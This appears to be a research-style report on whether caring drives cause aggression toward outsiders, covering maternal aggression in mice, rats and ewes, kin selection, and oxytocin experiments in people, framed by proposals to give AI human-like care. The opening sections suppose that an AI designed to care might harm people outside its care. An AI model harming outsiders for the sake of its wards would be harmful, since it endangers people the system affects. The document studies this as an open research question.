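# Partiality in caring drives: harm to outsiders in animals, people and AI designed to care

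## What is a caring drive, and in what ways can it be partial?

A caring drive is a motivation to promote and protect the welfare of particular others for their own sake. It makes a mammal nurse her young, a bird feed its chicks and a person sit up at night with a sick friend. In many species the carers are also dangerous to strangers. A mouse that has recently given birth retrieves stray pups, licks them and crouches over them to nurse them. She will also bite and kick an unfamiliar male near the nest. Martín-Sánchez, Valera-Marín and colleagues (2015), in *Wired for motherhood*, put adult males into the home cages of females that had given birth five days earlier. These mothers attacked sooner and for longer than virgin females. Other mothers, who met a male in an unfamiliar cage with no nest, did not attack him.

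Some AI researchers want to build systems that care about people in something like the way a parent cares about a child. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has proposed giving AI maternal instincts. If attacking strangers is part of caring, such a system might harm people outside its care. But if evolution linked aggression to caring only because the link kept mouse pups alive, designers could perhaps build a system that cares without being aggressive.

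In this report, a ward is whoever the carer cares for, such as a child, a mate, the user of an AI product or, in the most ambitious proposals, all of humanity. An outsider is anyone else the carer's actions affect. Biologists and psychologists more often write about the in-group, which is the group an individual belongs to, and the out-group, which is a group it doesn't belong to. These terms only partly match ward and outsider. A nurse's patient is her ward but may not belong to any of her groups. People from the same country share an in-group, but most of them do very little for most of their compatriots.

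Much of the biological evidence concerns oxytocin, a hormone and brain signalling molecule involved in birth, nursing and social bonding. It is a chain of nine amino acids. Triki, Daughters and De Dreu (2022) point out in *Oxytocin has 'tend-and-defend' functionality in group conflict across social vertebrates* that the versions in fishes and birds differ from the mammalian one by only one or two amino acids. This similarity reflects a long evolutionary history, so biologists look to oxytocin for a mechanism of care that very different species might share.

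AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system's goals agree with human goals. Many systems get their goals from a reward function, which scores outcomes as good or bad and so shapes what the system learns to pursue. For example, programmers might reward a system for points in a video game and let it learn by trial and error which moves earn them. Care-based AI motivation covers any design meant to make an AI want people's welfare for its own sake, rather than only obey instructions. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, in *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, recommends human caregivers as a model for alignment, since they already raise intelligent beings who share their values but may come to reject them. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, starts from people's innate social and moral drives.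 He reasons that if humans can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like machines probably can too.

*recreating the caring drive*, a 2023 post on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical research, describes the drive in animals. A mother is a powerful agent that comes to want good things for a much weaker one. She has no notion of spreading her genes, but she has to identify her baby, keep track of it, foresee how it might hurt itself and guess at needs it cannot express. The post proposes looking for training conditions that reliably produce the same motivation in a machine. It also describes faults in the natural drive. Parents short of food may feed one offspring and let the others die, and a desperate parent may abandon a baby and try for another later. These faults harm the offspring, whereas partiality concerns what happens to everyone else.

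### Zero, small and negative weights

The statement that care is partial can mean that it reaches some individuals and not others (selectivity), that outsiders count for less than wards (priority), or that harm to an outsider is itself attractive to the carer (hostility). Writers often run these together, and evidence for one then passes as evidence for another. A little notation keeps them apart. Suppose that a carer chooses whichever action makes the following sum largest:

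w₁W₁ + w₂W₂ + … + wₙWₙ

Here Wᵢ is the welfare of individual i and wᵢ is the weight the carer gives it. Let a ward's weight be 1. Under selectivity, an outsider's weight is zero. For example, a father packs his daughter's lunch without thinking about what the rest of the class will eat. Under priority, an outsider's weight is positive but smaller than the ward's. A woman who sees two children struggling in a swimming pool pulls out her own son first, then goes back for the other child. Under hostility, an outsider's weight is negative. A football supporter is delighted when a rival club's striker breaks his leg, even in a season when the two clubs never meet.

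The size of the weight a carer gives to outsiders matters as well as its sign. Suppose an action raises the ward's welfare by 1 unit and reduces an outsider's by 5. A carer who gives outsiders zero weight goes ahead. So does one whose weight is 0.1, because 1 − 0.5 is still positive. The carer holds back only if the weight is above 0.2. Priority alone therefore protects outsiders only weakly. A carer with a weight of −0.1 would go ahead even if the ward gained nothing, because it values the outsider's loss at 0.5, whereas a carer with zero weight would then have no reason to act.

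Psychologists try to measure weights of this kind in people, usually as a welfare tradeoff ratio. *An accurate and efficient measure of welfare tradeoff ratios* (Qi, Vul and Powell, 2025) uses λ for this ratio in the formula "own welfare plus λ times the other person's welfare". Here the chooser's own interest takes the place of the ward's above. Suppose Alice can either keep $5 and leave Bob with nothing, or give Bob $10 and get nothing herself. If money stands in for welfare, she should give Bob the $10 only if her λ toward him is above 0.5. If she keeps the $5, nobody can tell whether she likes Bob moderately, is indifferent to him or wishes him ill. Qi and colleagues make the same point about someone who refuses to lend a coat on a cold night. She may value her own warmth slightly more than the other person's, or she may want the other person to be cold.

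Suppose Alice has a third option, $5 for each of them. If she still takes $5 for herself and leaves Bob with nothing, she has refused to give him money at no cost to herself, which suggests a weight below zero (at exactly zero, the two options tie). Researchers studying hostility need an option like this, or one in which the chooser must pay to do harm, to distinguish malice from neglect. Even then, λ measures behaviour, so it reflects concern for reputation and social norms as well as any real concern for Bob.

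A weighted sum is also an incomplete description of caring. Gopnik (2023) argues in an essay that a carer does more than add another person's goals to her own, because caring includes helping someone pursue goals that differ from the carer's and may even conflict with them. This is a fair objection to the formula as a theory of care, but a weaker objection to it as a description of partiality, because the weights specify only whose welfare counts and by how much, not what welfare consists in. For example, a mother who pays for her son's degree even though she thinks it foolish still gives his welfare more weight than that of other people's children.

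### Why evolution makes care selective

The standard explanation comes from the British biologist W. D. Hamilton. A gene that makes an animal help others at its own expense can still spread if the beneficiaries tend to carry copies of the same gene. Hamilton (1964) worked out when this happens, and biologists now write the condition as

rb > c

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient and r is their genetic relatedness. Cost and benefit are in units of fitness, roughly the number of offspring that survive. Suppose that helping costs 1 unit and brings the recipient 3. For a full sibling r is ½, so rb is 1.5 and the gene for helping spreads. For a first cousin r is ⅛, rb is 0.375 and it does not. For a stranger r is zero, and no benefit, however large, can make up for the cost. In Hamilton's own illustration, an animal whose genes strictly determined its behaviour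 would give its life for more than two brothers or more than eight first cousins, and never for any single individual.

Biologists define relatedness so that a stranger counts as zero. Any two members of a species share many genes, so relatedness measures only similarity above the average. *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* gives it as r = (Q − Q̄)/(1 − Q̄), where Q is the probability that the two animals carry identical copies of the gene and Q̄ is the same probability for two randomly chosen members of the population. When the recipient is no more similar than a random member, Q equals Q̄ and r is zero.

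*The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II* (Hamilton, 1964) proposed that an animal will *seem* to value its neighbours' fitness against its own in proportion to their relatedness: ½ for a sibling, ⅛ for a cousin, nothing for a stranger. These coefficients behave like the weights above, so the rule produces priority among kin and selectivity against everyone else. Animals don't calculate relatedness, but rely on cues that are only as precise as they need to be. Herring gulls accept strange chicks for the first two or three days after hatching and drive them away by the end of the first week, at about the age when chicks begin to wander into neighbouring nests. Sooty terns, which nest on the ground, learn to recognise their own young within four days, whereas noddies, which nest in trees where no chick can stray, never learn to recognise their own.

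Some cases don't fit the rule easily. Hamilton mentions emperor penguins that have lost a chick and are desperate to foster another. Martín-Sánchez and colleagues housed virgin mice with a mother and her litter, and the virgins crouched over the pups more often than the mother did. Researchers also dispute how much the rule explains. In its most general form it holds for every trait under natural selection, whether or not kinship is involved, and *The inclusive fitness controversy* accepts that this leaves room for doubt about what it shows about social behaviour in particular. The prediction that care should follow cues of kinship still holds as a rough guide, but it may not hold for every species.

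Under Hamilton's rule, selection can favor treating strangers ruthlessly. It favors taking resources from a full sibling only if the taker can use at least half of what the sibling loses. For a half-sibling the fraction is a quarter, and for a stranger any gain is enough. Hamilton thought we should expect the attacks that many social animals make on newcomers. But an animal that robs a stranger for food is acting as if the stranger's weight were zero. Hostility, in the sense of a negative weight, would lead an animal to harm a stranger even when this left the attacker worse off, which biologists call spite.

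Spite can satisfy Hamilton's rule only if r is negative, because the "benefit" to the victim is a negative number. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, show that this requires the victims to be less genetically similar to the attacker than the bystanders who gain from the reduced competition. Say the chance of sharing the gene is 0.1 for victims and 0.3 for bystanders. Relatedness to the victims is then (0.1 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or about −0.29. An attack that reduces the attacker's fitness by 1 unit and the victims' by 7 is favoured, because −0.29 times −7 is about 2, which is more than the attacker's loss of 1. If the attacker cannot tell victims from bystanders, the two probabilities are equal and r is zero. The harm is then favoured only if the attacker itself benefits, which makes it selfish.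 Patel and colleagues conclude that earlier models of indiscriminate spite had overlooked this benefit to the attacker. Spite, too, is favoured because the attacker's relatives gain, so selection does not favour harming an animal at a loss merely because it is a stranger.

All of this concerns fitness, which is different from what an animal wants. A desire to hurt rivals could spread because hurting them usually brought food or territory. The animal would then have a negative weight in the psychological sense, even though its behaviour was selfish in evolutionary terms. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* draws this distinction, and describes spiteful acts as rare in animals but surprisingly common in people. Some male mice appear to find attack rewarding. In *Attack Repertoires in Outbred Male CD1-Mice Are Associated with Nucleus Accumbens Neuroligin-2*,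 males chosen for their aggressiveness learned over seven days to press a lever that let in a younger, subordinate male, whom they then attacked. They had no young to protect, so the result is evidence that hostility exists but doesn't show whether caring produces it. Hamilton's rule by itself does not predict hostility toward strangers, but evolutionary models in which groups fight one another suggest it could arise through parochial altruism, which means accepting a personal loss both to help one's own group and to harm another.

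### Defensive and offensive aggression

An attack on an outsider need not come from hostility. Defensive aggression is meant to remove a threat, while offensive aggression is meant to gain something from a party that poses none. Rodent researchers make a similar distinction. In *Prenatal Cocaine Disrupts Serotonin Signaling-Dependent Behaviors*, offensive behaviour serves mainly to obtain resources, while defensive behaviour protects the animal, its young or its territory. The motives differ in strength as well as purpose. *On the Importance of Both Dimensional and Discrete Models of Emotion* cites an experiment by Lagerspetz in which offensively motivated rats crossed an electrified grid to attack another rat. Defensively motivated rats would not, presumably because a rat trying to get away has no reason to cross a painful floor toward its opponent.

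A carer may attack in defence whatever weight it gives to the victim's welfare. A parent may knock down a man who is threatening her child and be sorry to have hurt him. Offensive attack requires only that this weight be low enough for the gain to outweigh the victim's loss. Triki and colleagues separate the motives for fights between groups in a similar way. In their account, an individual is more likely to join in when it cares about its own group, has a negative concern for the other group, expects a threat from that group, or will improve its reputation by taking part. The attack looks the same in each case, so an observer has to vary the threat and the possible gain to identify the motive.

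A mother mouse's attack on an intruder at her nest is hard to classify as offensive or defensive. Its purpose is defensive, since infanticide by mice other than the parents is common, as *Inhibition of the medial amygdala disrupts escalated aggression in lactating female mice* notes, and a strange male is therefore a real danger to the litter. But *Sex Differences in the Regulation of Offensive Aggression and Dominance by Arginine-Vasopressin* reserves "defensive" for attacks in defence of the animal's own body. It treats maternal aggression as a separate and probably mixed category, which has elements of both the offensive and the defensive pattern. Mothers can also protect their young without attacking. Wild rat mothers block the entrance to the burrow, which keeps an intruder out without injuring it, and *The tube-plugging test* uses this habit as a laboratory measure.

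The biological evidence bears on AI only if harm to outsiders comes from caring itself, or from some feature of how animals acquire the drive, one that engineers would reproduce, and not just from the competition among genes that shaped animal parents. The harm would also have to still occur when a reward function replaces hormones and kinship cues, and when the wards are all of a company's users or all of humanity instead of a single litter.

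## Do animals attack outsiders because they are caring for young?

Mothers of many species nurse their young and attack strangers in the same few weeks. A mother's concern for her young may itself make her attack, or the hormones of pregnancy and nursing may trigger both behaviours separately. Experimenters can test this by inducing a female that has never been pregnant to care for young, then seeing whether she also attacks. They can also interfere with one behaviour in a mother and see whether the other changes.

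### Ewes and strange lambs

A ewe accepts her own lamb within hours of its birth and butts away any other that tries to suckle. The neuroscientists Keith Kendrick and Barry Keverne and their colleagues worked out much of how this happens. The review *Maternal behaviour and lamb survival* describes how rising levels of the sex hormone oestradiol late in pregnancy increase the number of oxytocin receptors in the ewe's brain. When the lamb stretches the birth canal, a spinal reflex triggers the release of oxytocin. The oxytocin raises levels of noradrenaline and several other signalling chemicals in the olfactory bulb, where the brain first processes smells.

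According to Poindron, Lévy and Keller (2007), in *Maternal responsiveness and maternal selectivity in domestic sheep and goats*, birth makes a ewe willing to mother any newborn and, at the same time, prepares her olfactory bulb to memorise the smell of one in particular. The new willingness shows in how ewes respond to amniotic fluid, the liquid that covers a newborn lamb. The fluid repels them throughout pregnancy but strongly attracts them around the time of birth. Keller and Lévy (2012), in *The main but not the accessory olfactory system*, describe a related change in the olfactory bulb, which Kendrick's team recorded in awake ewes. During pregnancy, the cells responded to the smell of food and none responded to lambs. After birth, many cells responded to lambs, and a few responded most to the ewe's own lamb.

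Researchers can stop a ewe from learning her lamb's smell while leaving most of her care in place. Ewes with no sense of smell nurse any lamb. Ewes also nurse any lamb if researchers partly anaesthetise their amygdala, a brain region that receives signals from the olfactory bulb, for the first eight hours after birth. Blocking noradrenaline in the olfactory bulb reduces the number of ewes that learn their lamb's smell, without disrupting their care. First-time mothers with no sense of smell licked their lambs less and called to them less often, but they still nursed. A ewe can therefore be willing to feed lambs without rejecting strangers. The rejection depends on her learning her own lamb's smell, a separate process that birth also sets off.

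Even a ewe that was indifferent to a strange lamb would have a reason to drive it off, because it would take her milk, so butting it doesn't show hostility. Ewes are also very exact about which lambs they let suckle. Keller and Lévy report that Burger and colleagues identified 133 compounds in lambs' wool, then dressed strange lambs in jackets sprayed with a synthetic copy of the scent of the ewe's own lamb, but the ewes still rejected them.

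### Nursing mice and rats

Researchers usually measure maternal aggression with the resident-intruder test, in which they put another animal into the mother's home cage, as Martín-Sánchez and colleagues did with males. In *Oxytocin in the medial prefrontal cortex regulates maternal care, maternal aggression*, Sabihi, Dong and colleagues (2014) gave each mother rat a female intruder of about her own weight for ten minutes, with the pups still in the cage. They stopped one session because the intruder and some of the pups had wounds.

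A mother's aggression begins in late pregnancy, before there are any pups to defend. In mice it peaks between the fourth and tenth days after birth, according to *Altered maternal profiles in corticotropin-releasing factor receptor 1 deficient mice*, and taking the pups away just before a test does not reduce it. *Neuroendocrine regulation of female aggression* (de Moura Oliveira and Bakker, 2022) describes the aggression fading over the second half of nursing and disappearing around weaning. So a mother doesn't need to see her pups in danger at that moment to attack.

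Not all nursing mothers attack outsiders. In *Maternal aggression driven by the transient mobilisation of a dormant hormone-sensitive circuit*, Stagkourakis, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested 126 nursing mice with young female intruders on three consecutive days. Only 42% attacked, although all were nursing litters. The proportion varies between experiments. In *Inhibition of the medial amygdala disrupts escalated aggression in lactating female mice*, all eight mothers attacked male intruders.

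Virgin females provide a more direct test. Martín-Sánchez and colleagues studied virgin mice, which they called "godmothers", that shared a nest with a mother and her litter. Within two days of the birth, godmothers were retrieving scattered pups about as fast as the mothers did. Yet they showed little aggression toward a male intruder, even when the pups were in the nest. In one of these tests, the male attacked a pup and the experimenters removed him.

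In an older experiment by McDermott and Gandelman, however, some virgin mice became aggressive after nine days with newborn pups, which the experimenters replaced every day. But the aggressive virgins had more and larger nipples than the peaceful ones, so contact with the pups had probably changed their hormones. In another early study, virgins were given sex hormones for 19 days and were then suckled by foster pups. These virgins attacked intruders, although they produced no milk.

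Care could still cause the aggression if virgins care less strongly than mothers, and there is some evidence that they do. Nursing mice press a lever to obtain a pup far more often than virgins do, and they pick up a stray pup as soon as they have sniffed it, whereas virgins hesitate at first. Perhaps only mothers' drive to care is strong enough to make them fight. If so, care and aggression should rise and fall together in mothers.

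Stagkourakis and colleagues studied a group of neurons in the ventral premammillary nucleus, a small part of the hypothalamus. These neurons also help drive fights between males. They were much more active in mothers that attacked than in peaceful mothers or virgin females. In slices of brain tissue, the neurons fired more when exposed to oxytocin or to prolactin, a hormone that promotes milk production and was ten times more abundant in the blood of nursing mice. When the researchers switched the neurons on with light, aggressive mothers attacked within seconds. Silencing the neurons shortened attacks, and destroying them made attacks much rarer.

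Then the researchers switched on the same neurons with no intruder in the cage. Control mothers carried all their scattered pups back to the nest within a minute. Many of the stimulated mothers had retrieved no pups after three minutes, although none attacked a pup. Each group had only five mice, but the effect was large. If the urge to care drove the attacks, we would not expect activating the attack neurons to stop mothers caring for their pups. The result fits better with the idea that caring and attacking arise in the same hormonal state and then compete for control of the animal.

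Hormones alone also do not explain the attacks. Delivering prolactin and oxytocin straight into this part of the brain for four weeks did not make virgins attack, and it made them worse at looking after pups. Switching on the neurons in virgins or in peaceful mothers led only to more sniffing. Pregnancy must make other changes first. The Francis Crick Institute's *Signal to nurture* describes how pregnancy hormones produce lasting changes of this sort in the brain's parenting circuits without continued contact with pups.

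Female mice do not seem to enjoy fighting for its own sake. De Moura Oliveira and Bakker describe experiments in which females that had lived with a male fought about as much as males did, but unlike males, they did not find the fights rewarding and would not work for the chance to attack. These females had no young, so the result bears only indirectly on mothers, but it does show that female mice can be highly aggressive even without young to care for. Female Syrian hamsters without young are also highly aggressive, and attack intruders of either sex.

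### Does oxytocin drive the attacks?

The best evidence that oxytocin promotes maternal attack comes from Bosch, Meddle and colleagues (2005), in *Brain oxytocin correlates with maternal aggression*. They compared mothers from two lines of rats, one bred for high anxiety and the other for low. The anxious mothers attacked a virgin intruder more. During these encounters, oxytocin release rose in their paraventricular nucleus, the part of the hypothalamus that makes much of the brain's oxytocin, but fell in the calm mothers'. When the researchers blocked oxytocin receptors there or in the central amygdala, the anxious mothers became less aggressive. Infusing oxytocin into the paraventricular nucleus of calm mothers tended to make them more aggressive.

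*Neurohypophyseal Peptides and Maternal Aggression*, a conference abstract on the same lines of rats, reports that the anxious mothers also spent more time in contact with their pups, and describes them as overprotective. This fits the idea that stronger care leads to more aggression. But the breeders had selected the rats for anxiety, which could explain both the attentiveness and the aggression.

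In other experiments, care and aggression changed in opposite directions. When Sabihi and colleagues blocked oxytocin receptors in part of the prefrontal cortex, mother rats attacked sooner and more often. At the lower of two doses, they also retrieved fewer pups. In *Effects of Chronic Central Arginine Vasopressin (AVP) on Maternal Behavior*, vasopressin, a hormone closely related to oxytocin, increased care and reduced fighting. In a test with an intruder three days into nursing, treated mothers spent 728 seconds caring for their pups and 16 seconds fighting, compared with 435 and 30 seconds for untreated mothers. The difference was gone by the tenth day. In mice, infusing the stress signal corticotropin-releasing factor into the brain greatly reduces maternal aggression without changing other maternal behaviour.

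Oxytocin can have opposite effects even within a single brain region. *Early Life Adversity and Adult Social Behavior* notes that blocking oxytocin receptors in the paraventricular nucleus makes mothers less aggressive in some rat strains and more aggressive in others. Oxytocin therefore doesn't simply promote either kindness or aggression.

### Killing other females' young

Motherhood often makes female mice less dangerous to strangers' infants, which are outsiders too. Females that have never given birth often kill pups. Mei, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Antagonistic circuits mediating infanticide and maternal care in female mice*, traced this to cells in the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis. This region and the medial preoptic area, the brain's main centre for maternal behaviour, inhibit each other. Before motherhood, the killing circuit dominates. After a female gives birth, the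 caring circuit becomes more excitable and the killing circuit less so.

NYU Langone Health reports that its researchers prevented infanticide almost completely by blocking the killing circuit. In nearly all trials, activating the circuit made both mothers and childless females attack pups within a second, though they rarely attacked adults. New mothers tended to spare all pups, not just their own. Here the change that makes a female care for young also removes an aggressive response, which benefits outsiders too. Similarly, *A holistic review of fatherhood in humans and non-human animals* describes oxytocin neurons in male mice that inhibit a circuit for killing pups.

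Meerkats, a species of African mongoose, live in groups in which one dominant female does most of the breeding and the others help raise her pups. Dominant females kill the pups of subordinates, and pregnant subordinates sometimes kill pups too. In *The evolution of infanticide by females in mammals* (2019), Lukas and Huchard compared mammal species and found that females kill infants more often in species that breed in groups, typically where another female's young compete with their own for food, shelter, help or social position. Kinship gave the victims little protection, as females occasionally killed the infants of close relatives.

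Infanticide of this kind is offensive aggression, and it may well serve the killer's offspring. It is harder to say whether the killer is thinking of her young, and in mice something as simple as hunger can trigger attacks on pups. Neuroscience News' *Hungry Brain Rewrites Emotional Priorities* describes an experiment in which food deprivation led virgin females to attack pups they would usually have ignored or cared for, but only at certain stages of the reproductive cycle.

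### Prairie voles

Attachment to a mate raises the same problem. Prairie voles are North American rodents that form lasting pairs. Winslow and colleagues (1993), in *A role for central vasopressin in pair bonding in monogamous prairie voles*, showed that after mating, a male quickly comes to prefer his partner and to attack strangers. Blocking vasopressin in the brain prevented both changes, and supplying it produced both in males that had not mated. So one signal can produce both the attachment and the aggression, and the experiment gives no reason to think that the attachment causes the aggression. De Moura Oliveira and Bakker note that living with a male also makes female prairie voles more aggressive and less friendly.

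Researchers long thought that prairie voles needed oxytocin to form pair bonds. Kendrick wrote in *The Neurobiology of Social Bonds* (Neuroendocrinology Briefings, 2004) that bonds form only in species with many receptors for oxytocin or vasopressin in the brain's reward regions. Berendzen and colleagues (2023) used gene editing to breed prairie voles with no working oxytocin receptors. These voles still formed pair bonds, and the mothers still gave birth and nursed.

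In 2025 Annaliese Beery's group at Berkeley studied friendships between voles without the receptor. These voles took longer to develop a preference for a familiar companion of the same sex, and lost it more easily in a larger group. They were also less inclined to reject strangers. They were still sociable, but distinguished less sharply between familiar and unfamiliar animals. This resembles the ewe without a sense of smell, although the vole loses part of a signalling system rather than a memory of one individual lamb.

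### Fights between groups

Wild chimpanzees defend territories and sometimes kill members of neighbouring groups. *Oxytocin reactivity during intergroup conflict in wild chimpanzees* (Samuni et al., 2017) measured oxytocin in the urine of chimpanzees in the Taï forest of Ivory Coast. Levels were higher around conflicts with neighbours than at other times, in both males and females. They were related to how closely the group kept together, not to how threatening the rivals were. The data are correlational, so oxytocin may help chimpanzees stand together in a fight, or standing together may release oxytocin.

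Triki and colleagues reviewed this kind of evidence from fishes, birds and mammals. They concluded that oxytocin increases concern for the in-group and readiness to defend it, and found little or no evidence that it creates ill will toward outsiders or a desire to exploit them. Wild meerkats spent more than twice as long on guard after an injection of oxytocin. Estrildid finches, small songbirds that live in pairs all year, defended their territories less when researchers blocked their oxytocin receptors. One of the mouse studies varied who the intruder was. Resident males normally bite intruders of a different strain more than intruders of their own. Males without oxytocin receptors were more aggressive than normal males toward their own strain, which suggests that oxytocin restrains attacks on insiders.

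There is some evidence on the other side. Marmosets given their own species' form of oxytocin became less generous to strangers, but this falls well short of hostility. Triki and colleagues acknowledge that they had to interpret animal behaviour fairly freely to infer preferences from it, and that some of the studies were only correlational or tested only one sex. They also point out that bee colonies fight lethal wars even though bees have no equivalent of oxytocin, so group conflict does not require it.

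### Caring for others' young

Many animals look after young that are not their own, which would be rare if caring depended on hostility to outsiders. Mother rats show no particular preference for their own pups, according to *Conserved and differing functions of the endocrine system across different social systems*. Xiao, Chen and colleagues describe mouse mothers caring extensively for unrelated infants in *Concerted actions of distinct serotonin neurons orchestrate female pup care behavior*. Gandelman and colleagues saw virgin mice help with deliveries in communal nests, and in about half of the observations the virgins cared for the pups more than the mothers did.

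Adoption is less common in the wild, but it happens even in species that fight their neighbours. In *Altruism in Forest Chimpanzees* (2010), Boesch and colleagues describe 18 adoptions of orphans in the Taï forest, where Samuni's team also worked. Half of the adopters were male, and genetic tests identified only one of them as the father. Adopters carried the orphans, shared food with them and supported them in conflicts. These chimpanzees were still dangerous to neighbouring groups.

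Animals sometimes care for the young of another species. *Cross-genus adoptions in delphinids* (Carzon et al., 2019) reports that a wild bottlenose dolphin in French Polynesia looked after a calf that was probably a melon-headed whale, although she already had a calf of her own. Such adoptions are rare, but birds that cuckoos exploit routinely care for the wrong species. A reed warbler will keep feeding a cuckoo chick several times the warbler's size because the chick's open mouth and rapid calls are enough to stimulate feeding.

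## Does oxytocin make people favour their own group and fight others?

Researchers cannot breed people without oxytocin receptors, as they did with voles, so they usually give volunteers oxytocin in a nasal spray. About 40 minutes later, the volunteers play games for small sums of money or make choices on a screen. Others do the same after a placebo spray, and in double-blind experiments neither the volunteers nor the staff know who took which. Most of the volunteers have been young men. These experiments show whether a hormone involved in caring changes how people treat insiders and outsiders, but they don't test caring directly, because the volunteers are not looking after anyone.

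The best-known account is "tend and defend", proposed by the Dutch psychologist Carsten De Dreu, one of Triki's co-authors, and his colleagues. They argue that oxytocin makes people look after their own group and fight outsiders who threaten it, but doesn't make them attack harmless outsiders for gain. The review *Oxytocin conditions intergroup relations through upregulated in-group empathy, cooperation, conformity, and defense* (2016) gives the fullest version, in which oxytocin makes people empathise with members of their group, follow its norms and trust one another, and this may lead to discrimination and sometimes to defensive aggression.

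### A game with two pools

De Dreu's team first made the case in *The neuropeptide oxytocin regulates parochial altruism in intergroup conflict among humans* (2010), which reports three double-blind experiments with 49, 77 and 75 men. In the main game, each man belonged to a group of three that faced another group of three. He received €10 and could keep it or put some of it into either of two pools. Each euro had these effects:

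| Use of one euro | The man himself | Each of his two fellow members | Each of the three outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | +€1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| First pool | +€0.50 | +€0.50 | 0 |
| Second pool | +€0.50 | +€0.50 | −€0.50 |

A selfish man keeps all his money, because each euro he puts in either pool returns only 50 cents to him. A euro in the first pool costs him 50 cents overall and gives his two fellow members a euro in total, so he should contribute if he values their welfare more than half as much as his own. If all three members put in all their money, each ends up with €15 instead of €10.

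The second pool helps the group no more than the first, and its only extra effect is to take money from outsiders. A man who prefers it is therefore acting as if making outsiders worse off were good in itself. This makes the game unusually good at distinguishing favouritism from hostility.

Men who had taken oxytocin put more into the first pool than men who had taken the placebo, and they also expected more cooperation from their own group. Oxytocin did not change contributions to the second pool, according to a summary of the results by Triki and colleagues.

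In the third experiment, each man played a version of the prisoner's dilemma on behalf of his group. In this game, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both refuse than if both cooperate. The researchers varied how much each man could gain by exploiting a cooperative rival and how much he could lose to a hostile one. Oxytocin made the men less cooperative only when the rival could do serious damage. De Dreu's team concluded that the hormone promotes defensive but not offensive aggression.

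In this experiment, "aggression" means refusing to cooperate in a game played for money. A man can do this to protect his group without wishing to hurt the other side, much as a rat mother can block her burrow instead of biting an intruder. The experiment therefore shows at most that oxytocin makes men more cautious on behalf of their group.

### Dutch, German and Arab names

The following year, the team studied nationality instead of groups formed in the laboratory. *Oxytocin promotes human ethnocentrism* (2011) reports five experiments on ethnocentrism, the tendency to see one's own group as central and superior. Two of them used moral dilemmas in which the men could save several people by sacrificing one. In one dilemma, described in Scientific American's *The Prejudice Hormone*, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a switch would divert it onto a track where it would kill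 one person, who was Dutch, German or Arab. Dutch men given oxytocin were less willing to sacrifice a Dutchman than a German or an Arab.

Two other experiments used the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair names with positive or negative words. Scientific American explains that the men pressed one key for a positive word or a Dutch name, such as Maarten, and another for a negative word or a foreign name, such as Ahmed or Helmut. Then the researchers switched the pairings. Someone who responds faster when "Maarten" and "wonderful" share a key presumably associates them more closely. The remaining experiment tested whether the men were more willing to credit their own group than another with emotions that people tend to consider uniquely human.

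Across the five experiments, oxytocin mainly increased favouritism toward the in-group and, to a lesser extent, derogation of the out-group. The paper nevertheless suggested that oxytocin plays a role in "the emergence of intergroup conflict and violence". No participant fought anyone. The trolley result doesn't require ill will either. If oxytocin makes a man value Maarten's life more and leaves his view of Ahmed and Helmut unchanged, he will spare Maarten more often than the other two.

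Chen, Kumsta and Heinrichs (2011) objected in a letter to the journal, *Oxytocin and intergroup relations: goodwill is not a fixed pie*, that people can become fonder of their own group without becoming less fond of anyone else. De Dreu's team wrote in the title of their *Reply to Chen et al* (2011) that goodwill may be unlimited but "oxytocin-induced goodwill is not".

The letter is right that favouritism and hostility are different attitudes, but favouritism can still harm outsiders when something is scarce. If a landlord with one flat to let grows fonder of Dutch applicants, he becomes more likely to turn Germans away, even if he likes Germans as much as before. In the terms used earlier, this is priority, and the 2011 experiments give much better evidence for it than for hostility.

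A later experiment, *Oxytocin, but not vasopressin, decreases willingness to harm others*, used dilemmas without rival groups. People on oxytocin approved less often of deliberately harming someone in person for a greater good, by about half a standard deviation compared with placebo. Their answers to less personal dilemmas did not change.

### Protecting other members of the group

In the 2010 prisoner's dilemma, a hostile rival threatened both the man making the decision and the rest of his group, so a man who refused to cooperate might have been protecting only himself. De Dreu, Shalvi and colleagues (2012), in *Oxytocin Motivates Non-Cooperation in Intergroup Conflict to Protect Vulnerable In-Group Members*, separated the motive to protect oneself from the motive to protect the group in an experiment with 102 men.

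Each man again represented a group of three. If both representatives cooperated, everyone received 7. If both refused, everyone received 6. A representative who refused while the other cooperated won 8 for himself and his group. If he cooperated while the other refused, he and his group could lose, and the researchers varied this loss separately for him and for his two fellow members. In the vulnerable condition they received 1, which was 5 less than if he had also refused. In the safe condition they received 5, which was only 1 less.

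Oxytocin made men refuse cooperation more often when they themselves were safe but their fellow members were vulnerable. Men on oxytocin whose fellow members were vulnerable also refused more often than they expected their rivals to, by about 0.8 of a choice out of five. De Dreu and colleagues compared them to a mother bear defending her cubs. They warned that such pre-emptive refusals could provoke rivals to retaliate, creating the threat the men were trying to prevent.

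The men had met their "cubs" that day, in groups that the experimenters formed on a trivial basis. If the result is sound, people can become defensive on someone's behalf without kinship or a long attachment. But the experiment divided 102 men among eight combinations of spray and payoffs, about 13 in each, and the main result depends on a three-way interaction among these factors. Oxytocin had no detectable effect when the man himself was also vulnerable, which is the condition most like the 2010 game, where it did have an effect. The 2012 experiment therefore did not clearly repeat the earlier finding, although the men in this condition were already refusing often, which may have left little room for an increase.

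### Attackers and defenders

A larger study, also co-authored by De Dreu, tested attack and defence separately. In *Oxytocin promotes coordinated out-group attack during intergroup conflict in humans*, Zhang, Gross and colleagues (2019) assigned 480 men to contests between three attackers and three defenders. In each round, every man received 20 units of money and chose how much to spend on his side's fighting strength. If the attackers spent more in total than the defenders, they divided the defenders' remaining money, and the defenders got nothing. Otherwise, everyone kept what he had not spent.

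Suppose each attacker spends 8 units and each defender spends 7. The attackers win by 24 to 21. They take the defenders' remaining 39 units, which adds 13 to the 12 each attacker has left. If nobody had spent anything, all six men would have kept 20. The defenders cannot take anything from the attackers, so the attackers' spending is purely offensive.

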